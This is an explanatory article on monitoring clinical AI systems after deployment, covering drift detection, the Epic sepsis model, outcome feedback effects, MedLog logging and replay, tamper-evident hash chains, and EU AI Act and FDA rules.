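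Tracking which patients trigger alerts may reveal that the model has been replaced, for example if their average lactate level falls. Running the old version on the same patients, with only the new one sending alerts, reveals the change case by case. The four US health systems in the *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* ran both versions of Epic's sepsis model this way. This works when the hospital knows about the update, but a supplier that replaces a remote model without notice rarely leaves the old one running for comparison.

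### Input monitoring against performance monitoring

Kore and colleagues used the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural test of both approaches, with 239,235 chest X-rays from 2016 to 2020 and a classifier for 14 findings. The classifier's average AUROC barely changed during the first wave, but the detector that combined images and outputs flagged both the start and the end of the wave, with a delay.

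They conclude that performance is a poor guide to whether the inputs have drifted. Input drift is also a poor guide to whether performance has fallen. If the AUROC was accurate, the classifier still worked on the new patients, and a drift alarm would have led to a re-evaluation that found little wrong. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* distinguishes between these possibilities and discusses what action a hospital can justify when its monitors disagree.

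The flat AUROC may also be unreliable. When Kore and colleagues changed the mix of patients from two hospitals, scores averaged over all findings moved by less than 3%, while scores for single findings were more likely to change. The study took its reference labels from software that reads radiologists' reports, and drift can affect such software too.

Detection also took many images. The researchers raised the share of men by replacing part of each sample. Samples of 500 X-rays never gave a p-value below 0.1, even with half the sample replaced. With 4,000 X-rays, the detector detected the shift once 40% had been replaced. A large hospital takes 4,000 X-rays in days, but a small one may need months.

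The length of the window matters too. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicts death within two weeks. Their detector compared the model's outputs, again with MMD. It found no shift when they treated the pandemic as a single period, but found one in April 2020 when they used a moving 14-day window. Switching to a more sensitive troponin test, used to detect heart damage, caused no detectable shift at two hospitals. A change in the number of BNP tests (for heart failure) ordered at one hospital caused a shift and lowered the AUROC by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. Staff who change which tests they order have little reason to consider the effect on a mortality model that uses the results.

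### What happened with sepsis alerts

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine tested it on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* reports that the model ranked patients correctly 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% on Epic's fact sheet. This was mainly a failure of validation, since the model had never performed as advertised at that hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports later work showing that the model did worse at hospitals whose patients had more sepsis, cancer and simultaneous illnesses.

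The COVID-19 pandemic suddenly changed which patients hospitals treated. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The number of patients fell by 35%, partly because hospitals cancelled planned surgery, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained about the alerts, and the hospital paused them three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission.

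A chart of the alert rate could have shown the change earlier. In the second week, 10.6% of patients across the 24 hospitals had an alert, more than in any of the eight weeks before the first case. But the number of alerts fell slightly from the week before because the wards were emptying. A chart of the count would have missed the change, so a hospital needs the rate to detect drift, as well as the count to see how much work the alerts create. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been right, since the remaining patients were sicker.

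The second version of Epic's sepsis model, from 2022, is trained on each hospital's records. The validation study covered 227,091 hospital visits and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. But at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients with an alert had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copies another's setting could miss many cases or give its nurses too many alerts. In August 2025, 95 organisations were using the new version, while more than 100 still had the old one.

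Drift can also build up slowly. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, researchers trained a sepsis model on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised 7 more false alarms than it had on patients from 2008 to 2010.

### Agreement with clinicians

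In *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, five radiology societies suggest comparing an AI system's output with the radiologist's final report when no better answer is available. This takes little extra work because the report exists anyway, but it is less informative if the radiologist saw the output first. As the heart-sound experiment showed, people often side with a system even when its advice is always wrong, so when a system's accuracy falls, its agreement with the radiologists' reports can fall much less.

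Rising agreement is just as hard to interpret. Luis and colleagues had four readers at each site accept or reject AI reports in ten sessions over three months. Acceptance stayed near 72% at one site and rose from about 70% to 83% at the other, as estimated with their statistical model. The readers at the second site may have learned that the system was reliable, or they may have stopped checking. The researchers acknowledge that only a comparison with correct answers could distinguish these explanations. No single reader's chart crossed its limits.

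### Outcomes that come late or never happen

Measuring accuracy requires knowing what later happens to the patient, so a model that predicts 30-day survival cannot get its first full score until a month has passed. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests also checking the model's accuracy at predicting five-day survival, as an early warning. In imaging, an expert usually has to supply the correct answer, and *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) describes doing this continuously as too expensive.

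Waiting does not help if the alert changes the outcome. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of them would develop sepsis without early treatment. Treatment prevents 20 of these cases, and another 20 cases occur among the patients who were not flagged. In the records, 20% of the alerts appear correct instead of 40%, and the model appears to have caught 20 of 40 cases instead of 40 of 60. More effective treatment makes the model look worse, so a hospital might switch off a useful system.

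Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with a model whose accuracy never changed. When the probability of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the apparent share of correct alerts was off by about 65% of its true value, and the apparent share of cases caught by about 40%. They propose adding back the prevented cases:

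true share of correct alerts = observed share + (prevented cases per patient) / (alerts per patient)

In the example, this is 0.20 + 0.02/0.10 = 0.40. The hospital has to know how many cases the extra treatment prevented, which is difficult to estimate from records because doctors treat sicker patients more often. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, so it doesn't apply to Epic's sepsis model. So far, only simulations support the method.

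The error can also make a system look more accurate than it is. The validation of Epic's second version counted an infection as suspected when clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert can prompt both, which would make a false alert look correct. If nobody treated a patient's sepsis, it would not count as a missed case. Sepsis rates at the four health systems stayed at their earlier level after the switch, which is some evidence against a large effect.

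### Models that change one another's data

A hospital may respond to drift by retraining the model on recent patients, but those patients' outcomes reflect the model's earlier alerts. If an alert leads doctors to save a patient with very low blood pressure, the new data show low blood pressure followed by survival. A model retrained on many such cases will underestimate the danger, and so will a second model trained on the same records.

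A simulation study in *Annals of Internal Medicine* estimated the size of this effect with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results:

| Scenario | Loss |
|---|---|
| The hospital uses a mortality model and retrains it once | 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| The hospital uses a kidney injury model, then trains a mortality model | 8% to 15% of the mortality model's specificity |
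| The hospital introduces both models at once | 1% to 28% of each model's effective accuracy |

Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag. These results come from a simulation, so they depend on how often doctors act on the predictions and how well their actions work.

Subasri and colleagues, by contrast, found that retraining after a detected shift improved their model during the pandemic. The two results are compatible because the Toronto researchers tested their model on old records, so its predictions had never influenced anyone's treatment and contaminated the new data. A hospital with a live model can't assume its data are uncontaminated. The *Annals* researchers recommend simulating each model's updating strategy at each site beforehand and tracking when a prediction influenced a decision.

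### Withheld alerts and expert review

The cleanest way to measure a live model is to withhold its alerts from a few randomly chosen patients and track their outcomes. Ansari and colleagues point out that this is ethically problematic because patients without alerts may be at risk once staff rely on them. The hospital might also learn little. With 40 alerts a week, withholding 5% gives about 104 cases a year. If 20% of these patients have sepsis, about 21 patients with sepsis go without an alert each year, and the estimated sepsis rate is still uncertain by nearly 8 percentage points either way.

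Running the system silently before launch avoids this because nobody depends on the alerts yet, but it measures only the first months. The researchers who validated Epic's second version would have liked to test both versions silently, but the hospitals needed the alerts for patient care.

Clinicians can review a random sample of records without withholding alerts from any patient. They judge whether each patient had signs of sepsis at the time of the score. Reviewing 40 alerts a week is manageable, but missed cases are scattered among the other 460 patients. If 1% of those patients have sepsis, reviewers have to read about 300 records to find three missed cases, which takes 50 hours at ten minutes each. They can save time by sampling more heavily from scores just below the alert threshold, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Reviewers also see which treatment each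 patient got, which can influence their judgement.

The sample of records that reviewers check also has to match the current mix of patients. Suppose a system is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, and reviewers always read the records of 90 men and 10 women. They will report an error rate of about 9%. If the hospital's patients change from 90% men to 90% women, the true rate rises to about 19%, but the reviewers will still report about 9%. Kore and colleagues use a similar example to argue for tracking inputs even when a hospital also measures performance. They also suggest using a drift alarm to decide when to pay for expert labels. This saves money but can miss errors that occur without visible drift, so some review should continue on a fixed schedule.

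### Small groups and many charts

An overall chart can hide a fault that affects a small group, and a separate chart for that group takes a long time to detect it. If 5% of the 500 weekly patients need an interpreter, the hospital sees 25 of them a week. The chart described earlier signalled after 3,000 patients. With the same settings, a chart for this group would take 120 weeks to reach that number. Pooling data from several hospitals would shorten the wait, provided they use the same model in a similar way.

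Because their detector was less sensitive to changes among older patients, Kore and colleagues also warn that such monitoring could protect patients unequally.

Each added chart increases the number of false alarms. Fifty charts with the lower threshold of 15 would together give more than one false alarm a month. The hospital can reserve low thresholds for the groups and errors that worry it most, and have staff follow a short routine after each alarm. Someone first checks whether a data feed has broken or a laboratory has changed a test, then reruns the saved test cases. If their outputs have not changed, the cause is probably in the patients or the data. Clinicians need to review records only after these checks.

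### How many hospitals monitor their systems

Most US hospitals that use predictive AI say they check it. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) reports that in 2024, 82% evaluated accuracy, 74% evaluated bias and 79% monitored models after introducing them. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* gives lower figures for 2023, with 61% evaluating accuracy and 44% evaluating bias. The 2023 figures counted only evaluations on a hospital's own data, so part of the apparent improvement may come from a broader survey question in 2024.

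The 79% is also little help in judging whether a particular model is checked, because a hospital that monitors its sepsis alerts closely but never looks at its billing or scheduling models could still answer yes. ASTP/ONC (2025), the US government's health technology office, reports that fewer hospitals evaluated or monitored all or most of their models. Three-quarters of hospitals said that several bodies shared responsibility for evaluation, which can bring in more expertise but can also lead each body to assume that another is doing the work.

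*Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for surveillance after release. Gena Lawday, chief quality officer at UVA Community Health in Virginia, told Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals have defined owners for medications and equipment, but most may not have one for ongoing AI monitoring.

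## Logs, replay and the duty to keep records

Monitoring can show that a system's errors have become more common, but finding out why one patient got bad advice requires a record of how the system produced it. Medicine has no widely adopted standard for such records, as Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) point out in *A global log for medical AI*. The audit logs of electronic health records record what staff did in a chart and when, but not what an AI model did.

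### What a record has to contain

Noori and colleagues propose a format called MedLog, in which every call to a model gets its own record. Each record has nine fields: header, model, user, target (usually the patient), inputs, internal artifacts (such as retrieved text), outputs, outcomes and feedback. The software writes the first fields before the model answers and adds the rest later under the same event number, so even a failed call leaves a record.

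An invented record for the dizzy patient, with enough detail for *replay* (running the recorded input again to compare outputs), could look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Number 48213, Tuesday 15 September 2026, 09:12:07 |
| User and patient | Nurse N-207, patient P-5531 |
| Patient's message | "I started the new blood pressure tablets on Monday and I get dizzy when I stand up. Can this wait until my appointment on Thursday?" |
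| Exact input to the model | Full text after templating, including the chart data as they stood at 09:12 |
| Retrieved document | Leaflet on blood pressure drugs, edition 4, paragraph 2 |
| Versions | Model of 3 June 2026, "medications" template 15 |
| Settings | Temperature 0.3, at most 300 tokens, seed 7719 |
| Raw output | "Dizziness is common at first. You should wait until your appointment on Thursday." |
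| Text on the nurse's screen | Same as the raw output |
| Nurse's action | Sent without changes after 11 seconds |
| Outcome, added later | Patient fainted on 16 September |

The log needs the full text sent to the model, not only the patient's message. If a nurse corrects the medication list at noon, software that rebuilds the input from the current chart will send the model different text from what it received at 09:12. The log also needs separate entries for the model's raw output and the displayed text, because software can change a reply before displaying it, for example by cutting off a last sentence that says when to seek emergency help.

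### A fault that nobody saw at the bedside

Logs can also reveal faults that no single case would expose. In one of four trials of MedLog, Noori and colleagues collected 223,840 records from BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care patients in Bern, Switzerland. Clinicians had already noticed frequent alarms just after admission. The logs confirmed that 16.5% of all alarms came within the first hour, and the hospital stopped sending those early alarms to physicians.

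Clinicians had not noticed that a patient's predicted risk fell as the last laboratory result got older. Among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 when the result was under 2 hours old to 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. A clinician could easily mistake this fall for recovery. The researchers believe the model partly uses a recent test as a sign that doctors are worried. Doctors also order fewer tests for patients who look well, so part of the fall may reflect real differences between patients.

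BEACON's developers tested for this effect before release and found only a minor one. Their test excluded times when blood pressure or lactate measurements were missing, which is when the problem is worst.

### Investigating one case

After the dizzy patient faints, the hospital finds the record by patient number and date. The investigators first check that the nurse saw the same text that the model produced. They then replay the case on the same model version, with the same template and settings. They do this 100 times with different seeds, because at temperature 0.3 a single draft could differ by chance. Next, they restore one older component at a time and run another 100 drafts for each, with these invented results:

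| What the investigators restored | Drafts that told the patient to wait |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 91 of 100 |
| The previous model version | 89 of 100 |
| The previous edition of the leaflet | 92 of 100 |
| The previous template, version 14 | 6 of 100 |

The difference comes from the template. Version 15, which the hospital introduced on 9 September, contains several edits, including a new line telling the model to avoid unnecessary appointments. When the investigators delete only that line, the count falls to 7, so the other edits account for little of the difference.

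Restoring one component at a time can miss a cause. If the new template and the new model would each produce "wait" on its own, undoing only one of them doesn't change the output. When no single restoration helps, investigators should go back to the last configuration that gave good advice and add the changes one by one.

The hospital then has to find the other patients. Suppose version 15 handled 4,000 messages before the hospital withdrew it. The investigators replay all 4,000 with version 14 and compare the new drafts with the recorded ones. This can find cases that a search for "dizzy" would miss, such as misspellings and patients with other symptoms. If the advice differs in 4% of cases, clinicians have 160 records to read. Some of these differences are due to chance, and replaying the messages with version 15 would show roughly how many. Clinicians should start with patients who were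 told to wait, because some of them may still need a call.

### When replay fails

Replay does not always reproduce the original advice. Recording the random seed helps only if the provider's software accepts one and the server's arithmetic is repeatable. Otherwise, investigators have to run the case many times. If the bad advice appears in 5% of runs, there is a 36% chance that it won't appear in 20 replays and a 5% chance that it won't appear in 60.

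Another MedLog trial measured this kind of variation in a working system. At UC San Diego Health, a language model answered questions about patients' records for a report on sepsis care, and the software asked it each question several times. Pairs of answers to the same question agreed 95.4% of the time on average. Agreement was 98.9% on whether a patient had refused treatment, but 86.4% on whether the notes described an infection, a question that required more interpretation.

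Once a provider retires a model, the hospital can still read the logs but can no longer test what another template would have produced. A newer model is a poor substitute because it may respond differently to the same change. If the log includes the logprobs of the leading tokens, the hospital can at least see whether "call" was almost as likely as "wait".

The version in the log is only the provider's label, which can stay the same when the system changes. If a replay in October does not reproduce the advice from September, the system may have changed, or the September advice may have been an unlikely random output. Comparing the system's answers to the same saved test messages in both months can help distinguish these explanations. A fault on one of the provider's servers is even harder to trace, since customers usually cannot see which server handled a request.

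*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when a system is made up of several AI agents, no single log captures the complete decision, because the evidence is spread across the agents. MedLog can give all the steps a shared run number so that investigators can put them back in order. During a replay, investigators also have to supply the recorded results of each search or booking, because letting the agents act again could book a second appointment.

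### Making changes to the log detectable

After an injury, the hospital or its supplier may have a reason to alter the log. A *hash chain* makes such edits detectable. The software computes a hash for each record from the record's content and the previous hash, as *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, sets out:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ r(i))

Here r(i) is the content of record i, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins the two pieces of data. If someone changes "wait" to "call" in record 500, the record no longer matches its hash. Recomputing that hash breaks the link to record 501, so they would have to recompute every later hash too.

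Deleting the newest records leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a tool that filters what AI assistants see on a shared screen, acknowledges this weakness in its own log. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) stores the chain's length and latest hash in a separate file, but on the same computer, so an intruder who controls that computer could change both. *Mandato* proposes regular checkpoints with timestamps from an outside service, which the log's owner cannot rewrite. Even then, the chain cannot show that a record was accurate when the software wrote it.

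### Privacy

The details that make replay possible are also sensitive. The record contains the patient's message and part of the chart, and it shows that a nurse spent 11 seconds on the draft. Every extra copy of patient data can leak, and staff may object to a log that times their decisions. Storage is a smaller obstacle for text, since 2,000 messages a week at 8 kilobytes a record take up less than 1 gigabyte a year.

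Strict access rules reduce these risks but slow investigations, as Anthropic's privacy controls did in 2025. Researchers have proposed several compromises, and each one gives up some ability to investigate:

| Compromise | What the hospital loses |
|---|---|
| Store references to chart entries instead of copies | Replay fails if the record system has overwritten the old entries |
| Record decisions and versions but no text | Investigators can see which version handled a message but cannot replay it |
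| Replace sensitive values with hashes | Replay requires the original values from another source |
| Keep full records for a sample of cases | Most affected patients have no full record |

Noori and colleagues suggest references and sampling, *PerceptFence* leaves out the text, and *Mandato* uses hashes. With hashes, a hospital can delete a patient's text without breaking the chain, and anyone who still has the original can prove it matches the hash. The software should add a random secret to each value before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider could work out a short entry such as "yes" by hashing every likely answer.

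Keeping full records for a sample of messages may be enough to find a cause, but not to identify all the affected patients. If the hospital in the example had kept full records for 5% of messages, it would have them for about 8 of the 160 cases in which the advice differed. Noori and colleagues also suggest keeping full records during pilots and after major updates, then sampling. This provides full records when flips are likely, but it cannot help with an update the provider did not announce.

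When a hospital uses a tool that gives medical advice, it seems better to keep every full record for a limited period, encrypt the records, and require a second person's approval before anyone opens one. When that period ends, the hospital can delete most of the text and keep the versions, settings and hashes.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's main duties apply to *high-risk* systems. The two groups that matter most in medicine are uses listed in Annex III, including the triage of emergency patients, and AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. A tool that drafts replies to patients may belong to neither group, depending on its intended purpose.

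Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, and Article 19 requires the logs to be kept for at least six months, as *Right to History* (2026) explains. Six months could be too short to preserve evidence of poisoned training data, which Abtahi estimates commonly takes 6 to 12 months to discover.

The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A medical system's log could therefore record that the system produced a draft at 09:12 and leave out the template version. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes stricter checks based on international standards, including version records that let an auditor reproduce earlier states of the system.

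Article 14 covers human oversight. According to *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), this includes people's competence and authority to override the system, and the risk of automation bias. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements on logging, oversight and robustness. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in Annex I products. The law firm Freshfields advises companies that the obligations themselves have not changed. They may still change for medical devices, because the regulation allows the European Commission to limit them where product law already provides equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August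 2027 to specify such cases.

Under the same regulation, the Act's high-risk duties apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The recital explaining this exemption does not say whether replacing the language model behind an unchanged user interface would count as a significant design change. Providers that want to avoid the new duties have a reason to argue that it would not.

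The regulation also removed the Commission's power to impose a standard template for monitoring plans. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Providers must still maintain a monitoring system and plan, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

### The FDA's rules in the United States

The duties in the United States depend first on whether the software is a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the boundary in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that is not legally binding but interprets a statute. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), decision support software falls outside the definition of a device only if it meets all four of these conditions:

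- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- It allows the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

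A program that matches a patient's diagnosis with current guidelines for high blood pressure can meet these conditions, but a sepsis alert can't because it supports a time-critical decision. Software that gives recommendations directly to patients is also a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules for some low-risk products. US law separately excludes administrative software, such as appointment schedulers.

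A tool that drafts replies for nurses is harder to classify. A nurse reviews every draft, but deciding whether a dizzy patient can wait may be urgent. She also probably cannot review the basis for the advice if she cannot see the template or the chart data the software selected.

The FDA cites automation bias as a reason for the fourth condition and warns that this bias increases when decisions are urgent. But the basis for one recommendation doesn't show whether the tool's version has changed, so a tool can meet all four conditions and still change silently.

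The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how manufacturers of medical devices can get approval for updates in advance. The plan lists the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application for each one. Other changes can still require an application, as the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

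Such a plan could require every update to pass a paired test with a limit on harmful flips. But the plan covers only changes that the manufacturer knows about. If the device depends on a rented language model, the manufacturer also needs its own tests to detect changes made by the model's provider.

The FDA also asked, in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), how developers and hospitals measure AI devices in use, what triggers a closer investigation, and how they respond when performance declines. It noted that developers test many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The FDA said the request was neither draft nor final guidance, so it created no new duties.

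### What the rules leave to contracts

Neither the AI Act nor these FDA documents set a maximum flip rate or require tests with reworded messages. They also do not require a notice on the clinician's screen when the model changes, or make providers keep old models available for replay.

Under the AI Act, the provider builds the logging function, keeps the logs it controls and monitors the system after sale. The hospital, which the Act calls a *deployer*, assigns trained staff to oversee the system, monitors its use and informs the provider of risks. It must also keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If a supplier runs the model on its own servers, an investigation needs records from both the supplier and the hospital, because the supplier may hold the exact input and the settings while the hospital holds the displayed text and the nurse's action.

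A hospital can also become a provider, for example by turning a general chatbot into a triage tool for emergency patients. The original supplier must then normally provide information and technical access. Steptoe notes that this obligation does not apply if the supplier has expressly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A hospital that ignores such a restriction would have to meet the provider's duties without this support.

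In the United States, the manufacturer is responsible for planning and testing changes to a medical device. If a tool does not meet the definition of a device, the FDA's rules on updates do not apply, and the hospital depends mainly on its own tests and its contract with the supplier.

The hospital's contract with its supplier can require notice before any change to the weights, system prompt, settings or routing. It can also give the hospital access to the supplier's logs and require the supplier to keep each old version available for a fixed period, such as a year. A large hospital group may be able to negotiate these terms, but a small clinic that buys a standard product probably can't. The clinic can still save the messages it sends and the drafts it receives.
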